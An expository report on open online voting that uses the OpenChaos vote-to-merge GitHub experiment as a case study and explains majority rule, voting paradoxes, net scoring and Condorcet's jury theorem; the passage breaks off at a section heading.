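# Open voting and its problems: vote weights, participation thresholds, bots and the tyranny of the crowd

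## An open vote in practice, and the terms needed to study it

In an open vote, anyone who can make an account may take part, and there is no fixed list of voters. Readers' votes decide which posts appear at the top of Reddit, strangers' votes decide which changes go into some software, and the holders of a digital token may vote on how to spend a common fund. Casting a ballot usually takes one click. "Open" describes who may take part; the ballots may be public or secret.

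Most of what scholars know about voting concerns elections and committees, where the voters and the options are known in advance. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, usually starts from the same assumption. Open votes differ from this kind of voting in several ways at once, and a small software experiment from January 2026 had nearly all of these differences.

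### OpenChaos

On 5 January 2026 a programmer who publishes as Max put a small website on GitHub, a service where programmers store code and work on it together. The site showed a countdown and a list of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, in this case the site's own. Max explained the rule in *I Built a Codebase That Evolves Itself Through Democracy*. Anyone could submit a pull request or vote for one with a thumbs-up, and every Sunday the one with the most votes would be merged, or made part of the project. Voters could change anything, including the rule, so Max compared the project to Nomic, a game whose players change its rules as they play. The only limit was that a pull request could not win if it broke the build, the step in which Vercel, the company hosting the site, turned the code into a working website.

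Software projects rarely give strangers this much power. Robertson (2026), in *How do open source projects make decisions*, compared 16 projects and bodies and found three ways of settling a disagreement. Sometimes people with a defined role vote, and a written threshold determines whether the proposal passes. Sometimes the group looks for consensus, and any objector can block a change until a named body overrides the objection. Elsewhere one person, company or small group makes the final decision. Some projects now refuse code from outsiders. Robles and German (2026) point out in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* that an open-source licence lets anyone copy and alter a program but gives nobody a right to have a change considered. They describe maintainers who have stopped accepting code from outsiders because directing an AI coding agent to write a change takes them less effort than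 reviewing a stranger's version. In 2026 GitHub added settings that let a project switch pull requests off or limit them to collaborators.

OpenChaos drew about a dozen proposals in its first day. One of them, "Vote to shut it down", would have deleted all 7,108 lines of the project. It failed the build, so no number of votes could have carried it. On the fifth day Max's own proposal, a switch for a dark colour scheme, was in front with 228 upvotes, and Max withdrew it so that the first change would come from somebody else. Then the project reached the top of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. That Sunday, as Max (2026), in *What Happened When I Let the Internet Decide What Code Gets Merged*, reported, the first merge went to a proposal with 903 upvotes. (The post dates the merge to Sunday 12 January. That Sunday was the 11th.)

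The winning proposal made downvotes count. Until then the site had ranked proposals by upvotes alone. Afterwards it ranked them by net score, which is the number of votes for a proposal minus the number against it:

net score = upvotes − downvotes

Counting net score instead of upvotes can reverse a result. Suppose 500 people vote for proposal A and 450 against it, while 120 vote for proposal B and 10 against. A wins on upvotes, 500 to 120, but B wins on net score, 110 to 50. OpenChaos voted on the new rule under the old one, which had no downvotes, so people who opposed the change could only upvote a rival proposal.

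The next proposal in line was "Rewrite it in Rust". Rust is a programming language, and telling a project's owners to rewrite everything in it is an old joke among programmers. Somebody had attempted the rewrite, but the code did not build. The blog post *From Twitch Plays Pokemon to Open Chaos* (tumf, 2026) recorded 459 upvotes for the proposal, apparently just before the first merge. Just after the merge, Max listed it at a net score of 409, still ahead of the other proposals. Unless many people took back their upvotes, at least 50 had voted against it.

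During the second week the Rust branch began to pass its automatic checks. Another programmer read the code, concluded that the branch's votes came from its title alone, and submitted a much fuller rewrite. Max reports in *I let the internet vote on what code gets merged weekly* that the original finished the week with 458 votes and the rewrite with 18. Max concluded that democracy rewards memes rather than effort.

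I would put less weight on the comparison than that.

The fuller version arrived in midweek, probably after most of the Hacker News crowd had left. GitHub users can also upvote as many proposals as they like, so nobody had to choose between the two rewrites. Some of the 458 may have knowingly voted for the joke.

A proposal called "Chaos each day", which replaced the weekly merge with a daily one, beat both rewrites. It overtook the Rust rewrite on the Wednesday and was merged on 18 January with a net score of 788. A contributor had asked Max what hour would suit, Max answered 09:00 UTC, and the proposal was changed to match. By then it had several hundred votes, all cast on the earlier text. The Rust rewrite came second, 330 votes behind, and conflicted with code merged since its author wrote it.

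### Repairs without a vote

Max had promised a project without a dictator, but by the fourth day was overriding the voting procedure. The site showed 30 votes for a proposal that had 147, because GitHub sends long lists in pages and the site read only the first page. Waiting for somebody to propose a fix and for voters to approve it would have meant holding a vote with a broken count, so Max changed the code directly. Max did so again when the site hit GitHub's limit of 60 requests an hour.

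The list of proposals had the same fault as the list of votes. A user called Kl0ven opened 30 identical proposals, and since the site fetched only 30 at a time, the older ones vanished from the ballot page. The new proposals needed no votes to do this, so anyone who could submit proposals could take a rival proposal off the ballot. Max closed the 30 as spam and realized only days later that Kl0ven had been demonstrating a bug.

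On the following Monday the fault returned without an attacker. More than 40 proposals were open, and two of the most popular, the Rust rewrite and a plan to make the site look like a web page from 1999, had dropped out of sight. Max merged a repair at once and adopted the working principle that content changes wait for the vote, while repairs to broken infrastructure ship immediately. The principle is sensible, but somebody will always have to decide whether a given change is a repair or a new policy. Counting downvotes also changed the vote-counting system, and that change had gone to the voters. Max treated a wrong total as a bug and a new formula as a policy, which seems right.

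### The parts of a vote

The electorate is everyone entitled to vote. In OpenChaos, that meant anyone who had a GitHub account or was willing to open one. A ballot is one voter's recorded choice, here a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a proposal. The tally is the count of the ballots under a stated rule. When the site showed 30 votes instead of 147, it had tallied valid ballots incorrectly.

The status quo is what stays in force if no proposal passes. For OpenChaos this was the code as it stood on Sunday morning. Its position was weak because it was not on the ballot, and some proposal went in every week as long as one could build and merge cleanly. OpenChaos later had fuller written rules, which survive in a copy of the project. Under these rules, the highest net score wins, the newest proposal wins a tie, and a proposal with conflicts gives way to the next in line. They do not require the winning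 score to be above zero, and a voter who wanted no change could only downvote everything. If the three eligible proposals stood at −4, −9 and −20, the one at −4 would go in, even though more people had voted against it than for it.

A low-effort voter is someone who votes without studying the options, because voting takes almost no effort and a single vote hardly ever decides the result. "Chaos each day" won by 330 votes, so a person who spent an hour reading its code before voting would not have changed the result. Voting this way is a sensible response, and the term does not imply stupidity or malice.

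Evidence that such voters are common comes from Reddit. For *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recorded the clicks of 309 Reddit users for a year from August 2015, using a browser extension the users had agreed to install. The users voted on 41,540 posts, and in 30,421 cases (73%) they had opened neither the post's content nor its comments. Of those who voted, 31% opened one or the other before voting less than a fifth of the time, and 17% did so at least four-fifths of the time. Frequent voters were no more likely than occasional ones to vote without looking.

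The participants volunteered, and people who know that researchers are logging their clicks may behave better than usual, which would make 73% too low. But the figure may also overstate how many votes were uninformed, because a headline is sometimes the whole post and a user may have read the linked article elsewhere. A vote based on a headline also does less damage on Reddit, where it moves a post up or down a page, than in a project where it puts code into service. The study does not measure how well people vote on code, but it makes it hard to assume that voters have seen what they are voting on.

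### How an open vote differs from an election

If 40,000 of a town's 100,000 registered voters vote in an election, turnout is 40%. An open vote has no voter roll, so its turnout means very little. GitHub had more than 180 million users in October 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025), so the 903 upvotes behind the first merge came from about one account in 200,000. The share would be far larger among people who had heard of OpenChaos, but nobody knows how many they were.

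Voting with a thumbs-up also takes only a second, so people who barely care about the outcome vote alongside those who care a great deal. The time it takes to go to a polling station keeps away some of the people who barely care.

The set of voters changes while the vote is running. The leading proposal had 228 upvotes on the fifth day, and the winner had 903 on the Sunday, after the project had appeared on the Hacker News front page. Many of the people who decided the first merge had probably never seen the project two days before, and they had no obligation to keep using it or voting on it. Their votes could still affect later rounds. Max wrote that the leaderboard reset after the first merge, yet the Rust rewrite began the second week with its first week's score. The Board, a similar project in which the top request goes live twice a day, clears all votes after each round. This removes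 old support, but a request then has to attract enough votes within a few hours, so its timing matters.

OpenChaos accepted proposals at any time, whereas an election closes its list of candidates before anyone votes. An early proposal could therefore collect votes for a week before a better version existed, and authors could edit a proposal after people had voted for it. In the Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces, one reader asked whether a major change to a proposal should cancel its votes. Another doubted that a project could cancel other people's GitHub reactions.

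### What the case leaves open

The move from upvotes to net score was a choice between two formulas for counting votes, and many others exist. A formula that treats every vote alike gives someone who liked the title as much say as someone who read the code, and someone who cares a little as much say as someone who will have to maintain the result.

Deciding whose votes to count is harder when accounts are free. The thread on frontpage described a scenario in which a burst of bot votes just before the deadline passes a harmful proposal, and Max reported that people were discussing vote manipulation within 48 hours of the launch. Max's posts give no sign that fake accounts (extra identities run by one person or by a program) decided either merge, but they also describe no check that would have caught them.

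Open votes also differ in how many votes a proposal needs. tumf contrasts OpenChaos, which had no minimum of any kind, with GitConsensus, an earlier tool for merging code by vote. A sample GitConsensus configuration requires at least 5 votes and 65% approval. Under those settings, a proposal with 3 votes for and none against fails because too few people voted, and one with 60 for and 40 against fails because its approval is below 65%. OpenChaos would have merged either if it had the top score. Cody, a developer whose project has an AI agent build and merge the top-voted request each day, requires a net score of at least 5. One Hacker News reader suggested dropping the deadline and merging any proposal as soon as it reached a set number of upvotes. Each of these thresholds favors the status quo to some degree and gives opponents of a change a different way to stop it.

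The last question is what people may vote on. Max at first let them vote on everything, and the later written rules still did, "including these rules", while letting the maintainer reject obvious malware. These two provisions are in tension, since a proposal to delete the malware rule would be allowed. The build requirement was harder to vote away. Max noted that voters could remove the project's own tests, but a version that Vercel could not build would still not go live, because voters had no control over Vercel's servers.

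## Majority rule and its limits with three or more options

For a choice between two options, May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. The two options can be a proposal and the status quo. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets the problem out in numbers. A voter counts as 1 if they prefer the proposal, −1 if they prefer the status quo and 0 if they are indifferent. A rule turns the list of these numbers into one result: the proposal wins, the status quo wins, or they tie. May's conditions, in plain words, are:

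- Decisiveness: every possible list of votes leads to exactly one of those results.
- Anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the proposal is level or ahead and one voter moves towards it, it wins outright.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose the count is 40 to 40. If everybody switched sides, the count and therefore the result would stay the same, but neutrality requires the result to reverse. Only a tie meets both requirements. If one more person then votes for the proposal, it wins 41 to 40 by positive responsiveness, and it keeps winning as it gains more votes. By neutrality, the status quo likewise wins when it has more votes.

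Any other rule for a yes-or-no question therefore violates one of the four conditions. A two-thirds threshold violates neutrality, because a proposal fails with 60 votes for and 40 against, and also fails with those votes reversed. Giving some people's ballots extra weight violates anonymity.

Majority rule between two options is also strategy-proof (Wagman and Conitzer, *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*). A voter who wants the proposal to pass can only hurt it by voting no. This holds as long as each person has one ballot, since a voter with a spare account gains by using it. Majority rule also yields the largest possible total payoff if every voter gets 1 when their side wins and 0 when it loses (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010, *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*). This result depends on everybody having the same amount at stake, because 51 people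 with a faint preference still outvote 49 with a strong one.

### Majorities that go in circles

With three options, majorities can contradict each other. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published this discovery in 1785. Suppose three people run a website and must choose one of three front pages.

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
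| Cara | C | A | B |

If Ann ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B, then each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

Suppose the site starts with A and holds one vote a week on changing its front page. In the first week, C replaces A by 2 votes to 1. B then replaces C, and A replaces B, each also by 2 to 1. After three merges the site is back where it began, and a majority approved each step. The voting would never settle, because each front page loses to another one.

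The order of the votes can also leave everybody worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with four options and three voters, who rank them B-D-C-A, A-B-D-C and C-A-B-D. If the group starts with B, A beats B, then C beats A, then D beats C, each by 2 to 1. The group ends up with D, which every member likes less than B.

Cycles need options that exclude one another, but many proposals are compatible, such as a dark colour scheme and a faster build. Separate votes on compatible proposals can still go wrong, as Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker showed in 1998 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. In a version of that example with yes and no swapped, thirteen people vote on three proposals. For each pair of proposals, three people want those two and not the third. For each single proposal, one person wants it alone. The thirteenth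 person wants none. Each proposal passes by 7 to 6, so the project adopts all three, a combination that no voter wanted.

### Where a chain of majority votes can lead

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied votes in which the options are points in a space of two or more dimensions and each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal point. An equilibrium is a point that no majority would vote to leave. McKelvey proved that without an equilibrium, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. An equilibrium exists only when the ideal points balance in some unusual way, for instance when they lie symmetrically around a centre.

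In a small example of the chain, a project has two settings, each of which can be any number. Ann wants (0, 0), Ben wants (10, 0) and Cara wants (0, 10). The settings start at (3, 3), a compromise, and each new proposal has to beat the settings in force. The table gives each voter's distance from the settings, so smaller is better.

| Settings | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
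| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | (starting point) |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Ben and Cara |
| (6, −5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | Ann and Ben |
| (14, 4) | 14.6 | 5.7 | 15.2 | Ben and Cara |
| (−13, 4) | 13.6 | 23.3 | 14.3 | Ann and Cara |

Each proposal benefits two voters a little and hurts the third a lot. After four 2-to-1 votes, all three are much further from what they want than at the start. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to preferences that need not depend on distance, as long as they are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey concluded that under these conditions it is generally possible to design an agenda that ends at almost any point, including points that everybody likes less than some alternative.

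The theorem shows that such a path exists, but taking a group along it is harder, because the person setting the agenda has to know everyone's preferences and keep other proposals off the ballot. In the example, anybody could bring the group back by proposing (3, 3) again, which would pass 3 to 0. Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that majorities generally move much more easily towards the centre of the voters' ideal points than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central. This is reassuring for an open list to which anyone can add, but less so where one person picks the proposals.

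A voting procedure can also create a stable outcome. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers votes on one dimension at a time. In the example, Ann and Cara both want the first setting at 0, and Ann and Ben both want the second at 0, so separate votes end at (0, 0), Ann's preferred outcome, and stay there. Ben and Cara would both prefer (5, 5), but they can't propose it because it changes both settings at once.

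### Arrow's theorem

Majority votes on pairs of options produce cycles, so it is natural to look for some other procedure that does not. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any such procedure has a serious defect of its own. Arrow considered procedures that take each person's ranking of the options and turn them into one ranking for the group, with ties allowed in both. If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five of the following conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states formally:

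- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings people hold.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

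Majority votes on pairs fail only the second condition.

Condorcet's cycle also explains why the theorem holds. A set of people is decisive if the group ranking agrees with them whenever they all prefer one option to another, even if everyone else disagrees. By weak Pareto, the whole electorate is decisive. Suppose we split any decisive set with at least two members into two teams, Red and Blue. Red ranks the options A-B-C, Blue ranks them B-C-A, and everyone outside the set ranks them C-A-B.

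Red and Blue both prefer B to C, so the group ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, it matches Red's preference against everyone else's, because only Red prefers A to C. Otherwise, C is tied with or above A, and since B is above C, B is also above A. The ranking then matches Blue's preference against everyone else's, because only Blue prefers B to A.

One of the teams has now won against everybody else on one pair of options, which is enough for it to win on every pair. Suppose Red won with A over C, and let D be any other option. Suppose also that Red ranks A above C and C above D, while everybody else ranks C above both A and D. The group ranking puts A above C because Red wins that pair, and C above D because everybody agrees on it, so it must put A above D. We assumed nothing about how the others rank A against D, so by independence Red wins that pair whatever they think.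 Repeating this step covers the remaining pairs, so Red is decisive. Splitting Red and repeating the argument gives a smaller decisive set each time, until only one person, a dictator, is left.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Most open votes need only a winner, not a full ranking. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 separately published a companion theorem for this case. Wagman and Conitzer's version applies when there are at least three options, voters may have any preferences, and the rule involves no chance. Such a rule cannot be strategy-proof if every option can win under some set of votes and the rule has no dictator.

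Strategy-proofness leads to Arrow's theorem through the independence condition. If a rule is strategy-proof and one voter's change of ballot moves the win from A to B, the old ballot must have ranked A above B. Otherwise, a voter who honestly held that ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot instead. For the same reason, the new ballot must rank B above A. So B can take the win from A only if somebody moves B above A, and changes in how people rank other options cannot cause this. We can build a full group ranking by moving each pair of options to the top of everybody's ballot and seeing which one wins. This ranking meets Arrow's other conditions, so there has to be a dictator.

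The Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each place earns points, is easy to manipulate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four options A-B-C-D, B-A-C-D and B-A-C-D, and the places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter dishonestly ranks B last, B drops to 9 and A wins. Borda reportedly answered such complaints by saying that the method was meant for honest people. The example also shows that the Borda count fails independence, because the winner changed from B to A although no voter changed their ranking of A relative to B.

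Neither theorem measures how often these problems arise. Gibbard–Satterthwaite shows that for some set of ballots, a voter could gain by lying about their preferences. To exploit this, the voter needs a fair idea of how everyone else is voting, which a public running count provides.

### What each way out gives up

People have proposed many ways round these results. Each of them drops a particular assumption.

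| Way out | Assumption it drops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on two options at a time | There are three or more options | The order of the votes can decide the result |
| Single-peaked preferences | Voters may have any preferences | It fails once voters care about two things at once |
| Borda count | Independence | Voters gain by ranking a strong rival last |
| Grades, with the highest median winning | Ballots contain only rankings | Voters have to mean the same thing by each grade |
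| Adding up strengths of preference | Ballots contain only rankings, and strengths cannot be compared between people | Somebody has to measure the strengths |
| Chance | The rule is deterministic | A popular option can lose a draw |
| Payments | Voters may have any preferences | Voters must value money in a regular way |

Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite. Preferences over the time between merges could be single-peaked. If five voters' favourites are 1, 1, 7, 7 and 30 days, the middle one, 7, beats 1 by three votes to two and beats 30 by four to one. If the vote sets the time to the middle value, nobody gains by exaggerating. For example, a voter who wants 1 day and asks for an hour leaves the middle value at 7. The McKelvey example had two settings instead of one, and that was enough for every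 option to lose to some other option.

Grades avoid Arrow's theorem because they carry information that rankings leave out. Someone who calls A good and B acceptable has the same ranking as someone who calls A good and B terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that choosing by median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are rewritten for grades. But if people may differ greatly in what they call good, grades provide no more usable information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies. Voters can also sometimes gain by grading insincerely when the median grade decides.

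Adding chance to a voting rule helps less than it might seem. As Conitzer and Yokoo explain, Gibbard showed in 1977 that strategy-proof rules with a random element amount to little more than two kinds. One draws two options by lot and holds a majority vote between them. The other draws one voter by lot and adopts that person's favourite.

Another possibility is to weaken the demand for a proper ranking by requiring the group's strict preferences, but not its ties, to be consistent. Gibbard found that Arrow's other conditions then leave only rules under which each member of some fixed set of people holds a veto. A group of maintainers in which any member can block a change works in much this way.

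### Net score as a voting rule

Net score, which OpenChaos adopted with its first merge, is a grading method with three grades: +1, −1, and 0 for a proposal the voter skips. In *Dis&approval voting*, Alcantud and Laruelle (2016) proved that it is the only rule that treats voters alike and has three properties: consistency, faithfulness and compensation. Consistency means that if two separate groups vote on the same list and some proposals win in both, exactly those proposals win when the groups vote together. Faithfulness means that when there is only one voter, the proposals they approved win. If they approved none, the ones they left blank win, and if they disapproved of everything, all proposals tie. Compensation means that if every proposal has as many votes for as against, they all tie.

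Net score satisfies compensation, which means that one downvote cancels exactly one upvote. Alcantud and Laruelle give the example of a rule that has the other two properties but counts upvotes double. Suppose one proposal has 1 upvote, no downvotes and 5 blanks, and another has 3 upvotes and 3 downvotes. The first wins by net score, 1 to 0, but the second wins if upvotes count double, 3 to 2. Net score also ranks a proposal with 500 votes each way level with one that has no votes. A project in which a bad merge does more harm than a good one does benefit might want objections to count for more.

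Felsenthal (1989), in *On combining approval with disapproval voting*, compared net score with approval voting, in which voters may approve as many options as they like but cannot vote against any. Felsenthal concluded that a voter whose ballot could decide the result would never leave a blank under net score, and that if all voters follow their best strategies the two methods elect the same winner. The reason for the second result is arithmetic. If each of n voters marks every proposal up or down, a proposal with u upvotes has n − u downvotes, so

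net score = u − (n − u) = 2u − n

Since n is the same for every proposal, the one with the most upvotes wins. Downvotes can change a result only because some voters leave blanks.

Real voters do leave blanks. Alcantud and Laruelle call Felsenthal's claim about blanks controversial and point to a field experiment during French presidential elections in which people used the neutral option when they had it. They suggest people would rather abstain than express a random or false opinion. On a list of 40 proposals, most voters probably leave most of them blank, so those who downvote have more say than those who don't.

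Net score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, can reject the option a majority prefers. Suppose nine people vote on two proposals. Five prefer A but also find B acceptable, so they upvote both. The other four upvote B and downvote A. B wins with a net score of 9 to A's 1, although five of the nine voters prefer A.

| | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 |

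B wins 9 to 1, although five of the nine prefer A. Approval voting gives the same winner, by 9 to 5.

The case for this result is that nobody objects to B. If the website adopts B, five people get their second choice, which they said they liked. If it adopts A, four people get something they voted against. *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator* (Brams, 1988) defends approval voting on related grounds, because it tends to stop a candidate who is the favourite of the largest single group but whom the majority can't stand. In a 2007 experiment in France, François Bayrou, a centrist whom many people could accept, received more approvals than either Nicolas Sarkozy or Ségolène Royal, the two candidates who reached the presidential run-off, according to Mapping Ignorance's *To approve or not to approve* (2014).

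One objection to the result is that Brams's argument concerns an extreme candidate with minority support, whereas A has a majority. The five voters who preferred A lost because they upvoted both proposals, so their preference was not counted. The ballots do not show whether that preference was slight or strong, or whether the four downvotes on A came from serious objections or from a wish for B to win.

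A rule that always chose the option that beats each of the others one-on-one would choose A. But with four or more options, every such rule sometimes rewards voters for not voting. If the nine ballots are honest, B looks like the better choice for a website that all nine share, but the rule gives the five a reason to vote dishonestly.

### Why downvoting a rival pays

Upvoting both A and B leaves the gap between their scores unchanged, while upvoting A and downvoting B shifts it by 2 in A's favor. Suppose A has a score of 40 and B has 41, and a voter who upvoted both prefers A. Withdrawing the upvote for B would tie them at 40. Changing it to a downvote would lower B to 39 and let A win, but the voter would have recorded an objection to a proposal they like.

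In the nine-voter example no single voter could do this, but the five could together. If they all left B blank, B would still win, 4 to 1. If four of them downvoted B and the fifth upvoted it, the two options would tie at 1. If all five downvoted B, A would win by 1 to −1. Once every voter upvotes their favourite and downvotes the rival, the gap between the scores is twice the difference in size between the two camps, so the majority's favourite wins.

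When there is a third proposal on the list, two camps that downvote each other's proposals can both lose to it. Suppose two passers-by upvote C, which nobody else has noticed. If everyone votes honestly, B wins with 9, C has 2 and A has 1. If the camps behind A and B downvote each other's proposals, A has 1, B has −1 and C wins with 2. The Rust rewrite's net score on OpenChaos does not show how many of its opponents disliked it and how many downvoted it to help another proposal.

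### Similar proposals that split the vote

If each voter has a single vote, two similar proposals can take votes from each other and let a less popular one win. Jean-Charles de Borda raised this objection to single-vote elections in 1770. *Approval Voting*, an essay by one of that method's inventors, gives later examples. In New York's 1970 Senate election, two candidates divided the liberal vote and a Conservative won with 39%. In 1971, the Democratic nominee for mayor of Ithaca, New York, won with 29.1%, just ahead of the Republican nominee, while two independent Republicans took 31.8% between them.

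Vote splitting gets worse as the number of options grows. The essay rates how well a voting rule serves voters on a scale from 0% (no better than drawing a winner by lot) to 100% (always electing the option with the highest average value to voters). It assumes a large electorate of sincere voters whose values are drawn at random from a uniform distribution. With three options, single-vote ballots score 75%, the Borda count 86.6% and approval voting 87.5%. With k options, single-vote ballots score √(3k)/(k + 1), which is about 27% for 40 options. The essay gives no figure for approval voting with more than three options.

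Approval-style ballots prevent vote splitting only if enough people use them to support both similar versions. Suppose 30 voters like version X best, 30 like the similar version Y best, and 40 want Z, a different proposal. With single votes, Z wins 40 to 30 to 30. If voters may approve several options and a share d of X's and Y's supporters also approve the other version, X and Y get 30 × (1 + d) votes each, while Z still gets 40. X and Y beat Z only if d is more than one third.

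Supporters of X have a reason not to upvote Y as well, because doing so may make Y win instead of X. *Approval Voting* summarises a 1993 analysis of this situation by Myerson and Weber, who looked for outcomes in which each voter's ballot is the best reply to the expected result. A clear win for Z is one such outcome with single votes, but not with approval voting. Approval voting does have one in which exactly a third of the X and Y voters approve both X and Y, and all three proposals are about level.

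Under net scoring, the X and Y camps can also beat Z by downvoting it. If they all do so, and Z's supporters downvote X and Y, then X and Y score 30 − 40 = −10 each and Z scores 40 − 60 = −20. Z loses even if neither camp upvotes the other's version. But if more than a third of each camp also downvotes the other's version, X and Y fall below −20 and Z wins.

All of these calculations assume that voters see both versions before they vote. In an open vote, the second version may arrive after most of them have voted and left, as the fuller Rust rewrite probably did on OpenChaos. Approval-style ballots then help only if the earlier voters come back to vote on the second version.

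## Low-effort voters and the accuracy of a crowd

So far this report has treated a ballot as a record of what somebody wants, but it can also be evidence about a question with a right answer. Suppose a programmer proposes a change meant to make a website load faster. People who want a faster site make a mistake if they vote for the change and it slows the site down. Condorcet, who discovered majority cycles, also worked out in 1785 how often a majority gets such questions right.

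### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose one of two options is better, and each of n voters picks it with probability p. Let n be odd, so that there are no ties. The majority is right when more than half of the voters are right, and the chance of that is

P(n) = the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, all three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time, so the majority is right 57.5% of the time.

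The theorem has two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls competence and independence. Competence means that every voter has the same p and that p is above one half. Independence means that knowing whether one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. The table gives the majority's accuracy for groups of three sizes.

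| Each voter is right | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 51% of the time | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% of the time | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) adds voters two at a time. Two newcomers can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the other side. If a single voter is right 55% of the time, adding two more such voters corrects a mistake in 0.45 × 0.55² = 13.6% of cases and spoils a correct choice in 0.55 × 0.45² = 11.1%, which raises the group's accuracy by 2.5 points to 57.5%. When each voter is right less than half the time, newcomers spoil more results than they correct, which is why the larger groups in the top row do worse.

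Open votes usually have more than two options. List and Goodin proved in 2001 that if each person votes for one option, a large enough crowd still almost always picks the best one, as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular rival. This holds even if each voter is wrong more often than right. If 40% of votes go to the best of three proposals on average and 30% to each of the others, a crowd of 1,001 independent voters will almost never pick the wrong one.

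### Mistakes that voters share

Real voters differ in ability, but if they are independent, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as long as average competence stays above one half, according to the review of earlier work in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026). The review describes independence as perhaps the hardest condition to relax.

Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same misleading evidence. In an open vote, the most obvious shared evidence is the proposal's title. A public running count also influences all of them.

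Suppose 80% of proposals have a fair title, and each voter judges these correctly 60% of the time. The other 20% have a misleading title, and each voter judges these correctly only 40% of the time. Each voter is then right 56% of the time overall. If voters' errors were independent, a majority of 1,001 such voters would almost never be wrong. But misleading titles tend to make voters go wrong on the same proposals. A majority of 101 voters is therefore right about 79% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 or even a million is right only about 80% of the time, because a large crowd judges nearly all the fairly titled proposals correctly and nearly all the misleadingly titled ones incorrectly.

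Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this in 2013. As the crowd grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence favors the right answer, plus half the probability that it favors neither answer. Adding voters reduces the effect of errors that individuals make separately, but not of errors caused by a misleading title that they all rely on.

### Random votes and biased votes

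The damage that low-effort voters do depends on whether their errors point in the same direction. Suppose 100 informed voters are each right 70% of the time. On average, 70 vote for the better option and 30 against it, a margin of +40. Chance typically moves the margin by about 9 votes in either direction, so the group is almost always right.

Now 1,000 casual voters join and choose at random. The expected margin stays at +40, but chance now typically shifts it by about 33 votes, so the better option wins about 89% of the time. If 10,000 random voters join instead, it wins about 65% of the time. Some writers hope that uninformed votes will cancel each other out, which they call the "miracle of aggregation". The votes do cancel on average, but they can still change the result of any single poll. *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* applies this point to compulsory voting laws, which make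 the less popular candidate more likely to win if they add random votes.

A small bias that the casual voters share does more harm. If the 1,000 are each right 48% of the time, perhaps because the worse proposal has a funnier title, their expected margin is 480 − 520 = −40. This cancels the +40 from the informed voters, so the better option wins only half the time. With 2,000 such voters, it wins only about 19% of the time. Watching a single voter would not reveal a bias this small.

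In general, N casual voters who are right with probability q outweigh n informed voters who are right with probability p when

N × (½ − q) > n × (p − ½)

For the 100 informed voters, the right-hand side is 20. Casual voters who are 48% accurate outweigh them once there are more than 1,000 of them. At 45% accuracy the threshold is 400, and at 40% it is 200.

This happens only if voters share the bias. If 500 people lean towards one option for a bad reason and 500 lean equally towards the other, their errors cancel. A shared bias can also help by accident, as when voters prefer funny proposals and the funnier one is also better.

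The Reddit users whom Glenski and colleagues studied cast 73% of their votes without looking at the content. As a rough illustration, suppose 730 of 1,000 voters choose blindly and the other 270 are right 70% of the time, which is a guess. The majority would then be wrong only if the blind voters were right less than about 43% of the time. The crowd could still reach the right answer if the blind voters leaned slightly toward the wrong one, but not if they leaned strongly toward it, for example because most people found its title irresistible.

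### Why voters don't study the options

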